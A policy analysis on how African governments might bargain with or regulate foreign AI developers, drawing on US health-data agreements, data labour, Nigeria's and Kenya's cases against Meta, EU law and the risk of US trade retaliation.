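Zimbabwe publicly rejected its agreement in February 2026, partly because of the data terms. A government spokesman objected that Zimbabwe would supply the raw material for research without assurance of getting the resulting medicines. The US Embassy disputed the government's account of the $365 million offer.

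American health programmes in Zimbabwe ended in September. *Health Crisis Looms For Zimbabwe Following US Withdrawal Of Aid* (2026) cites the campaign group Health GAP's claim that American money had covered 54% of the country's health spending. It also cites a projection of more than 75,000 new HIV infections within a year if PEPFAR withdrew completely and nobody replaced the money. Ambassador Pamela Tremont said that the relationship would now turn to trade and investment, and listed AI and mining among the opportunities (*US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU*, The Zimbabwean, 2026).

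In April, Ghana refused to sign a proposed US health funding agreement. You et al. report that the agreement would have run for five years but required 25 years of health records. The head of Ghana's data protection authority said that ten American entities could have used the data without Ghana's prior approval. allAfrica's *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal As Zimbabwe Rejects Terms* (2026) reports that Ghana will miss out on the funding too.

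| Country | Response to the data and specimen terms | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Signed, but reportedly declined a specimen agreement | American pledge of about $1.6 billion; privacy case continuing |
| Zambia | Held out for about ten months | Disputed clauses removed; American pledge of $1.52 billion; minerals talks continuing |
| Zimbabwe | Rejected the agreement | American health programmes ended |
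| Ghana | Rejected the agreement | No funding under the agreement |

The United States could do without Zimbabwe's records because so many other governments had agreed to share theirs. Zimbabwe's refusal protected its citizens' data, which was the government's stated aim, but the country lost money it could not easily replace. Zambia, with its copper, and Kenya and Tanzania, with their partial refusals, seem to have bargained more successfully than Zimbabwe, which refused completely and had little else to offer.

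Some governments also improved the specimen terms without refusing them. Public Citizen compared seven signed agreements and found that Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda had won the right to be told when the United States passes on a sample. Nigeria and Uganda also won acknowledgement in publications. However, all three agreements dropped the limit of ten recipients.

The agreements cover audits, outbreaks and medicines, but a ministry could bargain the same way with an AI company that wants hospital records. It could ask the company to test its medical advice in local languages before getting access. The company would have fewer ways to punish a refusal than the American government has, but it could look for records elsewhere.

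### Whether data labour gives a country influence

Data labour is paid human work that labels, writes, ranks or checks material used to train and test AI models. In 2023 Abungu and colleagues suggested that countries hosting this work could influence frontier development. Their argument relied on a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works as follows:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
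2. The model produces several answers to each new request, and workers rank them from best to worst.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the workers' rankings.
4. The main model answers many more requests, and the training process adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

The method needs human judgement, but the workers can be almost anywhere. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors. Nineteen answered a demographic survey. The largest groups were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American, and only one respondent was Zimbabwean.

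The Kenyans who worked for OpenAI through Sama labelled passages describing violence and abuse to help train a filter that would detect such material. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022, and ChatGPT came out nine months later.

#### Companies that left or cut back

Other companies have since reduced their work in Kenya. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut out Kenyan workers in March 2024. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama had tried to keep the work.

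Paying for 1,108 workers would be a small expense for a frontier developer. At the $12.50 an hour set in OpenAI's contract with Sama, 2,000 hours of work from each would cost about $28 million a year, or less than 0.005% of the largest cloud companies' expected spending in 2026. A developer could easily pay double if Kenya raised taxes or wages, as Abungu and colleagues suggested, but the contractor could also move the work elsewhere, and Kenya would lose the jobs.

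#### Specialists, synthetic data and automatic grading

Developers now want more help from people with professional knowledge. Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators in September 2025 and said it would greatly expand its team of specialists. Mercor, an American firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and engineers for such work, has reported average pay of more than $85 an hour. African professionals can do this work too, but they usually work online as individuals, and their governments may not know which developer they are helping.

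Models have also taken over some of the labelling. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares answers against written principles, which replaces many human judgements about harmful content. Developers also use training examples written by models, known as synthetic data. People may still choose the principles or check a sample, but a small team can supervise a lot of output.

A computer can often grade an AI model's answers in mathematics and programming. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a version of its R1 model, released in January 2025, by rewarding it when its final answer was correct or its code passed tests, so nobody had to rank those answers. The method works less well for medical advice or political questions, where a computer can't simply check the answer.

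Demand for people who can judge AI answers in African languages is the most likely to last. A fluent Hausa speaker can tell whether a warning makes sense or whether a joke is really a threat. But Hausa is spoken in Nigeria, Niger, Ghana and elsewhere, and Swahili is also spoken in several countries, so no single government could keep a developer from finding speakers in another country.

The 2023 claim therefore looks weak for general labelling work and only slightly stronger for language work. A government that blocked the work would put its own citizens out of a job, while the developer might face little more than a delay.

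### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Kenyan courts have put more pressure on a foreign technology company than any threat to withhold workers has. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama over working conditions. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was foreign and did not operate in Kenya. The employment court rejected this argument in February 2023. It also agreed to hear a separate case in which more than 180 moderators challenged their dismissal.

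In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases, so both could proceed. The ruling settled where the moderators could sue, but not whether Meta had harmed them. The dispute was continuing in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). Another 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama in August for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

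Another case is closer to AI rules because it concerns how an automated system behaves. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, allege that Meta's algorithms spread hateful posts during the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022. One of the Ethiopians is Abrham Meareg, whose father was murdered after Facebook users posted accusations against him. The claimants want Meta to change how its system promotes such posts and to compensate victims. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, and the next hearing there was due on November 12, 2026, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*.

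If the petitioners win, a Kenyan court could order Meta to change its algorithm. Meta might still appeal, or change it only in the region. The courts are also independent of the government, so Kenya's negotiators cannot offer to drop a private lawsuit in exchange for a concession.

Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2024 proposed to protect foreign clients from claims by their contractors' workers. The government could in principle offer companies that protection in return for safety commitments, but workers would then lose the right to sue those companies.

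### Skilled people

There are few reliable figures on how many AI researchers work in Africa or how many have left. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. That figure is worldwide and drawn from authors at a leading conference where African countries are poorly represented, so the African rate could be very different. Okolo and Raji say people leave because large companies in richer countries offer better pay and resources, and because many African universities lack specialised teachers and advanced computers. They also cite research that names Johannesburg and Lagos among the world's emerging AI hubs.

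A government can rarely gain influence by threatening to withhold its skilled people. It would have to stop them from leaving, which would violate their rights and encourage others to go while they could. Even those who stay can work remotely for a foreign developer. The developer can also recruit from other countries, so losing a few Kenyan engineers would hardly affect it.

Governments could achieve more by employing experts than by trying to stop them from working for others. Ten specialists at $80,000 each would cost $800,000 a year. That salary would not match an offer from a frontier developer, but some people would accept it to work in their home country or in public service. Experts who have emigrated can also advise a delegation part-time, and may know the developers better than anyone in the ministry.

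#### Standards bodies

A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission writes technical standards for AI. Each participating country has one vote. A draft international standard fails if fewer than two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it, or if more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. If 40 countries vote, 11 can defeat a draft by voting against it.

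African members would need allies to vote down a draft standard, and a negative vote is more persuasive when an expert can explain the technical fault. During drafting, an expert can also propose a requirement to test models in several languages. The standards are voluntary, but governments can refer to them in laws and tenders. The main obstacle is staff time. Companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, while a small national standards office may have one person covering AI and several other subjects.

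#### Safety testing

Kenya's experts would bring particular expertise in African languages to the network of testing institutes, but outsiders can do part of this work without them. Researchers at Brown University used machine translation to find GPT-4's failures in Zulu. Fluent speakers are more useful for finding errors that a translation program misses, or for judging whether an answer would really help someone cause harm.

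#### Negotiating teams

The health agreements suggest that skilled negotiators can improve a deal even when a government has little leverage. Uganda's agreement requires data activities to comply with the country's data protection law, and Human Rights Watch considers its safeguards against sudden funding cuts the strongest of the seven agreements. Uganda also won a promise in its specimen agreement that access to medical products would be proportional to countries' needs. Public Citizen concludes that negotiating skill, leverage and each country's priorities all helped shape the terms.

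African experts have also produced a detailed proposal for the WHO's unfinished system for sharing pathogens. Their group asked manufacturers to set aside 20% of relevant products during a health emergency, half to be donated and half sold at cost. Users would have to register, and each sample would carry an identifier so countries could trace it. More than 80% of the group's members reportedly endorsed the model, which a July 2026 meeting considered alongside a European alternative. But several of those members had already signed agreements with the United States on very different terms, which weakens their position.

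A similar team for AI could draft an incident-reporting rule before talks on Guterres's framework or the Manchester Compact get far. Delegations with few specialists often have to respond to someone else's draft, and may only discover what it means after accepting it.

### Which asset has the best prospects

| Question | Unpublished data | Data labour | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target need it? | Yes, to serve African users well | Less for general work; still for some language tasks | Developers need skilled people, but not specifically from Africa |
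| Can it find a substitute? | Often, by recording new speech or using other countries' records | Yes, other countries, models and automatic grading | Yes, from a worldwide labour market |
| Does the sender control it? | Yes for state records and secret tests; no for copies already released | Only partly, through labour law and taxes | No |
| Can the sender bear the cost of withholding it? | Usually, unless a donor can cut aid in response | Poorly, because workers lose their jobs | No, because it would have to restrict people's freedom to leave |
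| Can it be tied to AI rules? | Yes, especially to language tests | Weakly | Yes, by using expertise in talks rather than withholding it |

Unpublished data is the most promising source of bargaining power, particularly secret safety tests and new speech collections in widely spoken languages. The holder can offer the data to a developer on condition that it tests its public models and publishes the results. A demand for binding limits would fail because replacing the data would cost the developer much less than accepting the limits.

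Skilled people may bring more influence than data, although a government cannot withhold them. A few experts with steady funding could write those secret tests, attend the standards meetings and tell a minister which concession is worth having.

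## Writing African laws that foreign AI developers must follow

A government can also write its demand into law instead of offering a developer something in return. The law then covers every developer that serves the country's users, including those with no public contracts or data centre there. But a company in San Francisco may not obey a law made in Abuja or Nairobi. If it does, it may change its service only in that country and leave its model unchanged elsewhere.

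### Why companies follow EU rules outside Europe

European Union (EU) rules often escape both problems through the Brussels effect, which Anu Bradford argues depends on five conditions:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The government has the capacity to regulate, meaning expert staff and penalties that hurt.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they live, while investors can take their money to another country.
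- Companies would find it too difficult or costly to split the product into regional versions.

Developers can vary some parts of a frontier AI service by region but not others. Training a separate model for Kenya would cost far too much, so if a developer obeyed a Kenyan rule about how it trains or tests its core model, the change would affect users everywhere. Filters, age checks and privacy settings are much easier to vary. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. It restored the service with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

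| Condition | The EU | One African state | Many African states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | Yes | No | Not yet, but possibly if incomes and use of AI grow |
| Capacity to regulate | Yes | Limited | Better if they share experts, but they have no joint regulator |
| Strict rules | Yes | Easy to write, hard to enforce | Hard to agree on |
| A subject that cannot move | Users cannot; training sites can | The same | The same, though a company could no longer escape a rule by building next door |
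| A product too costly to split | Yes for training and core tests, no for filters and settings | The same | The same, though separate versions save less when more countries share a rule |

The main obstacle is the small size of the African market. On the rough estimate given earlier, the whole continent may bring a developer only $120 million to $480 million a year.

Okolo warns in *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa’s AI Moment* (Pan African Review) that regulators with few staff are more exposed to company influence, and notes that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's AI strategy. Even Brazil, a major market, removed content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category of its AI bill in 2025 after lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google.

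An African rule can change a model only if it requires something the EU does not, such as safety tests in Hausa. If Ghana adopted the EU's testing rules word for word, a developer that already complied in Europe would have nothing to change.

### Copying EU law without gaining its reach

African parliaments have followed the EU closely on data protection. Pollicy (2025), a technology organisation based in Kampala, calls the EU the main standard setter for digital regulation, although the United States and China also have influence. Governments have a commercial reason to copy the EU, which lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection it considers adequate. Sidney cites Morocco, which aligned its data rules with Europe's while presenting itself as a data hub for European markets.

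Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 shares many features with European data protection law. Companies need a lawful basis to use personal data, may use it only for stated purposes, and face restrictions on sending it abroad. Kenya's 2019 law is similar, and both laws cover foreign companies that handle the data of people in those countries.

But the penalties are often much weaker than the EU's. The EU can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for a serious breach, whichever is higher. Kenya's maximum is 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is *lower*, so no fine can exceed about $39,000. South Africa's maximum is 10 million rand, or about $600,000. Nigeria is an exception, because its regulator can impose a fine of up to 2% of annual revenue.

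EU law also affects Africa directly, because an African firm that sells an AI product in Europe has to obey the AI Act. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, counts this reach and the Brussels effect among the outside forces shaping African policy, but neither gives an African parliament power over a developer in California.

There is little sign that African enforcement has changed what companies do in other countries. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human, to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. The claimants won, but Worldcoin could comply without changing its scanners or its policy anywhere else.

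### Nigeria's dispute with Meta

Nigeria has gone further than any other African state in trying to make a large foreign platform obey its laws. The dispute involves four separate cases, which news reports often confuse.

| Who acted against Meta | Amount | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and consumer regulator | $220 million | Tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025; Meta was seeking a settlement in September 2026 |
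| Data protection regulator | $32.8 million | Regulator gave up the fine in a settlement in October 2025 |
| Advertising regulator | 60 billion naira (about $37.5 million) | Court struck down the penalty in June 2026 |
| A campaign group and five users | $200 million claimed | Court awarded $100,000 in September 2026; Meta can appeal |

Techpoint Africa puts the three regulators' penalties at $290.3 million in total, less than 0.2% of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion.

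#### The $220 million fine

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission and data protection regulator investigated Meta and its messaging service, WhatsApp, for 38 months. On July 19, 2024, the Commission fined them $220 million for violations that included sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation, according to ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection and consumer rights*.

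Meta appealed to a specialised tribunal and lost on almost every point. FCCPC (2025), the Commission's own statement on the April 25, 2025 ruling, reports that the tribunal upheld the fine, added $35,000 for investigation costs, and set aside only one of the Commission's orders. It also confirmed that a competition regulator may act on privacy. Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal* adds that Meta had to restore Nigerians' control over how it shared their data and confirm its compliance by July 1.

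On September 14, 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* reported that Meta was still negotiating with the Commission, almost 26 months after the fine.

#### The fine that Nigeria gave up

The data protection regulator separately fined Meta $32.8 million on February 18, 2025. It also ordered the company to get Nigerians' express consent before using their data for targeted advertising, to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and democracy, and to stop sending data abroad without approval. Meta challenged the orders in the Federal High Court in Abuja, which approved a settlement that November (allAfrica's *$32.8 Million Fine Dispute* (2025)).

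The terms of Nigeria's deal with Meta over a $32.8 million fine stayed secret until Premium Times, a Nigerian newspaper, obtained certified copies. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) reports that the regulator set aside the fine and its orders. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, paid the regulator's lawyers, and promised to use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its data protection. It also accepted duties on consent, impact assessments and data transfers abroad, which Nigerian law already imposed.

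The regulator's spokesman defended the deal as a way to correct breaches without harming business. Tracy Keshi, who works on technology policy at a Nigerian journalism centre, thought the deal reduced the pressure on Meta and might teach other companies that they can negotiate penalties away. But Keshi also saw some value in showing that the regulator could get commitments from a major platform.

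Meta also agreed to support a two-year data protection programme, which began in June 2026. allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026) reports that the programme should support research and policy work on AI, data transfers and platform governance. The regulator insists that its legal powers are intact, but it now depends on Meta for part of its research into rules that Meta will have to follow.

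#### The threat to leave

In 2025 Meta warned in court papers that it might shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria "to mitigate the risk of enforcement measures", BusinessDay reported. Meta did not mention WhatsApp. The Press Council of South Africa's *Nigeria’s users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025) presents the warning as a response to the tribunal's ruling on the $220 million fine. Premium Times links it to the data protection orders. This seems more likely, because Meta was challenging those orders in the Abuja court.

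A rough calculation suggests that the orders worried Meta more than the penalties did. The data protection regulator counted more than 60 million affected Nigerians. Suppose Meta earned $5 a year from each of them and kept 40% as profit, or $120 million a year. All three penalties would then cost it almost two and a half years of Nigerian profit, which is painful but cheaper than leaving for good. A permanent restriction on sending data abroad, however, would cost Meta money every year. If a separate Nigerian system cost more than $120 million a year, leaving would be cheaper.

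The Commission replied that leaving would not cancel Meta's liability. That may be correct under Nigerian law, but American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign governments' fines, so Nigeria would have to collect the fine from whatever Meta still owned or earned there.

Meta stayed and conceded very little in the data protection case. The warning may have influenced the settlement, but the regulator also faced a lawsuit it could have lost.

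#### Which company a regulator can reach

The advertising regulator lost because it exceeded its powers and did not give the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026). It had also pursued Meta's Nigerian company, and the court found too little evidence that this company acted as Meta's agent or was responsible for what happened on Meta's platforms, according to ThisDay's *ARCON vs. Facebook* (2026).

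The regulator had sued Meta, the American parent company, in 2022. Meta objected that it was a foreign company and had not accepted the court's authority, according to *Recent Regulatory Enforcement Updates in Nigeria* (2024) by the Nigerian law firm Templars. The regulator dropped that case in July 2024.

Private claimants had more success against the parent company. On September 25, 2026, a Lagos judge ruled that Meta had violated six applicants' privacy by profiling them for advertising. They had filed their claim only 254 days earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The judge gave Meta until November 20 to file a sworn statement that its data processing in Nigeria followed the law. But the $100,000 award was just 0.05% of what the applicants had asked for, and would be negligible for a company of Meta's size.

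The Lagos case also shows a limit of the Brussels effect. Meta argued that its terms of service made the profiling necessary to fulfil a contract with its users. Ireland's regulator had rejected that argument under EU law in January 2023, and Meta later changed its legal basis in Europe. More than three years afterwards, Meta was still using the argument in Nigeria, because privacy terms are easy to split by region.

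Some benefits of European law reach Nigerians. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that the privacy notices and consent options Nigerians see are part of a global system shaped by stricter rules in places such as Europe. Ndatse saw no strong evidence that the settlement had changed how Meta treated Nigerians' data.

#### What AI developers can learn from the case

An AI developer could probably leave Nigeria more easily than Meta could. Meta has tens of millions of Nigerian users and sells advertising to the businesses that want to reach them. A developer with few paying customers and no local office would lose less by leaving, and a regulator would have little to seize.

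The cases also moved too slowly for this kind of enforcement to control a frontier model. The competition case began in 2020 and was still open in September 2026. In that time, a developer would have replaced its model several times. To act in time, a regulator would need the power to demand documents or suspend a service during an investigation.

But Nigeria has shown that a regulator with clear powers can win against one of the world's largest companies if it gives that company a fair hearing. In July 2026 President Bola Tinubu told the same regulator, the Commission, to investigate AI platforms along with Meta, Google and X, after news organisations complained about unauthorised use of their work (allAfrica's *Tinubu Directs FCCPC to Investigate Meta, Google, X, AI Platforms* (2026)). A similar South African inquiry led Google to commit 688 million rand to the news media in November 2025.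 The Nigerian investigation could therefore win payments for publishers, but it has little to do with whether AI models are safe.

### A continental rulebook

Foreign developers would find it harder to escape a rule that many African states shared. The African Union (AU) could start from its 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data. States that join must create an independent authority that can issue warnings and fines. The convention also restricts the use of computers alone to make important decisions about people. This restriction covers some uses of AI but not the training or testing of a frontier model.

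The African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection took effect in 2023, nine years after its adoption, once 15 states had ratified it. Those states included Ghana, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia, but not Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa or Egypt, the continent's largest digital markets. Without them, the treaty put little pressure on foreign companies. It also left enforcement to national authorities, so a company that broke the rules in ten countries could face ten separate investigations.

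An AI treaty might not take as long, because governments can move faster when they want the result. The African Continental Free Trade Area took effect 14 months after leaders signed it, and the treaty creating the African Medicines Agency took less than three years. But under an AI treaty, each state would still have to pass its own law and hire people to enforce it.

### The national AI bills

Most African governments have started with strategies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted six AI documents published in 2024, by Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria, Zambia and the AU.

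Several countries have moved on to legislation. Four combined AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. One of them would require risk assessments and set penalties, but Okolo and Raji criticise it for not separating dangerous systems from harmless ones and for lacking technical requirements. A 2023 Kenyan bill proposed a licensing system and a professional society for AI and robotics, but critics thought it was too narrow and difficult to enforce.

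By June 2026 Kenya and Ethiopia had tabled draft AI laws, according to allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). In South Africa, a parliamentary committee has discussed an AI Act while the government redrafts its policy. Kenya is probably the most useful place to add a duty on frontier developers, because it has a draft law and already belongs to the international testing network.

The Nigerian cases suggest that such a law should name the company that develops the model, not just its local office, and state which body can fine the company and how it can respond. The law could also require each foreign developer to appoint a local representative, as the EU does for many providers of general-purpose models. That would make clear who must answer the regulator's letters, although a representative with no money could not pay a large fine.

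### What the EU can do that African regulators cannot

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine its provider, The Next Web reported that month. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million.

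An African parliament could copy all three powers but would struggle to use them. Suppose a developer has worldwide turnover of $20 billion and earns $10 million a year in profit in Kenya. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, or 60 years of Kenyan profit. The developer would leave rather than pay, and Kenyans would lose the service. The threat of a $5 million fine would be far more believable.

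Restricting market access has the same weakness, since the developer would lose only $10 million a year. Evaluation is more promising, because an African institute can test the public version of a model as an ordinary customer, without legal powers or the developer's permission. It would need the developer's cooperation only to test an unreleased version or one without its usual safeguards.

### Asking for evidence made for the EU

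A small regulator could save much of the cost by using work that developers already have to do for the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. An African law could require any developer that sells such a model in the country to give the national regulator the same evidence, with limited deletions to protect trade secrets.

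A duty to share existing test results would be much easier to enforce than a new testing regime. Suppose a full set of separate tests would cost a developer $5 million, while sharing existing results would cost $100,000 in legal work and secure access. If the developer earns $10 million a year in the country and would be excluded for a year if it refused, it should agree to the separate tests only if it thinks the chance of exclusion is at least 50%. A 1% chance would be enough to justify sharing existing results.

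Developers would worry more about leaks than about legal fees, especially if 20 regulators held copies. One regional office could hold the documents for several countries and let their officials read them there. The AI Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. An African regulator could therefore try to get some of the evidence from the Commission, which would add only one more place where it could leak.

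The AU and the EU could negotiate an arrangement to share test results. At their November 2025 summit, leaders repeated their support for trustworthy AI but did not agree on a joint framework for governing it, according to ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*. Sharing test results would be more modest than a joint framework, but it might still meet American resistance, as other digital rules have.

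This approach would give African regulators information but little influence over what developers test. European evidence may not show much about how a model behaves in Amharic, and there would be less of it if the EU relaxed its rules. A law could also require a short report on how the model behaves in the country's main languages, which would fill the most important gap. Developers would resist this more strongly than handing over copies of existing documents, because it would require new work.

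### Whether African ideas can spread without a large market

Spiniello argues that focusing only on market power misses another kind of influence. In Spiniello's view, Bradford's book *Digital Empires* makes countries outside the United States, China and Europe look like mere recipients of those powers' rules and technology, and says too little about where ideas and priorities come from.

Spiniello's main example is the AU's Continental AI Strategy, alongside the data convention, an AU data policy framework and a declaration on freedom of expression. Besides helping African governments coordinate early, these texts could lead other states to recognize more kinds of AI risk, such as electronic waste and water use. Spiniello does not claim that the AU has become a fourth digital empire.

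Sidney is more doubtful, arguing that Uganda, Kenya and Malawi have ambitious rules but markets too small to make foreign companies follow them. Egypt has a well-organised national system, but without a large market or a coalition behind it, other countries have little reason to adopt it.

The 2001 medicines campaign gives Spiniello's argument some support, but treaty text and blocking power helped that campaign, and African ideas about AI do not yet have either. Spiniello's examples are all documents that the AU produced. The argument would be stronger if an AU proposal had led to a specific duty in an international AI agreement.

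Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, writing for The Conversation Africa, argue that copying the European model will not work. The AU also rejects imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry", according to the Bennett School (2025) at the University of Cambridge. A regulator with five employees could hardly run a system designed for the EU, and European categories may leave out harms that matter more in Africa.

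African governments have good reason not to copy the whole AI Act, but a locally written law also needs staff and penalties. They could avoid some of the difficulty by using European test results and deciding for themselves which additional risks to examine. The AU could draft a short model clause that requires incident notices, access to European test results and a report covering a few widely spoken African languages. Each parliament could then add the clause to an existing bill without waiting for a treaty.

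## Combining levers and preparing for retaliation

A government that wants incident notices from a developer can require them by law, repeat the requirement in its tenders, and offer new speech recordings to companies that comply. The effects of these levers add up because they all act on the same company. Minerals are harder to add because the companies that buy cobalt do not build AI models. To use minerals as a lever, a government needs issue linkage, which means making agreement on one subject depend on a concession on another.

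### How issue linkage works and where it fails

Suppose the United States offers an African government a $40 million road in return for a guaranteed supply of a mineral, which is worth $50 million to Washington. The African government also wants AI safety tests in its languages. It values the tests at $6 million, and they would cost Washington $2 million to arrange. Washington has no reason to provide them as a favour. But if the African government accepts a $38 million road plus the tests, Washington still pays $40 million and the African government is $4 million better off, because the tests are worth more to it than they cost Washington.

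Different ministries usually control what a state offers and what it asks for in return. South Africa's communications department is redrafting the AI policy, but other departments handle mining rights and trade. A mining minister who accepted a smaller road in exchange for the tests would take the blame, while a colleague took the credit for the tests. A president can avoid this by giving one negotiator authority over both ministries.

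Different foreign parties also want different assets. Chinese refiners want cobalt, hard drive makers want ruthenium, American health officials want outbreak specimens, and AI developers want customers and language data. Only the developers and their home governments can give African states much influence over AI rules.

The other side can link issues too, and it often has more of them to link. The United States tried to make health aid to Zambia depend on a minerals pact, and Zambia did better by insisting on separate agreements. A government that relies on American aid, markets or military help should carefully consider the risk of retaliation before it starts linking issues.

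### The case for taking the road

Many African governments would take the full $40 million road, with good reason. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) cites a World Bank estimate that only 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. The African Development Bank puts the continent's yearly shortfall in infrastructure finance at $68 billion to $100 billion. *Africa’s Global Economic Edge* (Kugler and Schaefer-Brown, 2026) cites estimates that each $1 billion invested in mining and processing can add up to $280 million a year to national income and create up to 6,000 jobs.

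Voters can see those jobs. Safer frontier models would benefit all countries, including those that gave up nothing to get them, so a finance minister may reasonably prefer to let richer governments pay for safety.

The reply depends on how much a government must give up for its AI demand. In the example, getting the tests means giving up 5% of the road, a small sacrifice, while a demand for binding limits could mean giving up all of it. Richer governments also have little reason to pay for tests in Hausa or Amharic, so African governments cannot count on getting those tests free.

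Promised industry may not arrive either. In August 2025 Nigeria banned exports of raw shea nuts to attract investment in processing. Kugler and Schaefer-Brown report that the country could not process the surplus and that the rural women who gather most of the nuts lost income.

Even so, governments are mostly right to prefer roads when they bargain with minerals. Zimbabwe's lithium attracted processing plants, but no African state has yet used its minerals to win anything on AI. Governments would do better to use minerals for development and bargain over AI with assets they could never trade for a road, such as tender terms, secret tests and seats in talks.

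### What the other side can do in return

A developer that dislikes an African state's demand can refuse it, leave the market, or ask its home government for help. The third response is the most dangerous for the African state, because the US government can do far more damage than any one company.

#### Tariffs

Brazil is the closest comparable case. In July 2025 the United States opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which lets it penalise foreign practices it considers unreasonable. A year later it put a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) gave Brazil's measures on digital trade and electronic payments as one reason, alongside corruption, ethanol and illegal deforestation. Because the case combined so many complaints, it is hard to tell how much the digital rules mattered. By late November the United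 States had proposed further tariffs on Brazilian aircraft and sugar, and Brazil was considering countermeasures, according to Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix*.

The United States now routinely threatens countries over their digital rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and export restrictions over digital taxes and regulations that he said gave Chinese technology companies "a complete pass" (Butler, 2025). Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, South Korea, Switzerland and Liechtenstein are among the governments that have since agreed not to discriminate against American digital services, according to KPMG's *Trade agreement frameworks include commitments to refrain from discrimination* (2025). In February 2026 Indonesia agreed not to impose digital services taxes (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

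The EU kept fining American companies. In July 2026, a day after it fined Google €890 million, Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

Seven African countries already face new American tariffs, though for a different stated reason. Le360's *Trump’s tariffs* names South Africa, Algeria, Angola, Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria among 60 economies that Washington accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Affected South African exports have faced a 12.5% tariff since July 24, according to AmCham South Africa's *Washington Proceeds With 12.5% Forced-Labour Tariff on South African Exports*.

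Section 301 gives a government some warning, since the Brazilian case took a year and the forced-labour cases took a little over four months. In the forced-labour cases, USTR (2026) exempted raw materials that American buyers might otherwise be unable to get. A country that exports minerals may therefore avoid some tariffs, even if it cannot use the minerals to gain influence over AI.

#### Trade preferences

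The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) lets eligible sub-Saharan countries sell many goods to the United States duty-free. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress renewed it for a year in February 2026. In September 2026 Trump signed an extension to December 31, 2028, which covers Nigeria and 31 other countries (allAfrica's *NACC Welcomes AGOA Extension to 2028* (2026)).

The AGOA extension left the policy essentially unchanged, so the president can still remove a country that does not meet the conditions. One condition is progress towards removing barriers to American trade and investment, and an American official could describe an AI law as such a barrier. Ethiopia lost its access in January 2022 over abuses in the Tigray war. allAfrica's *U.S. Congress Clears AGOA Extension Through 2028* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's return remains uncertain.

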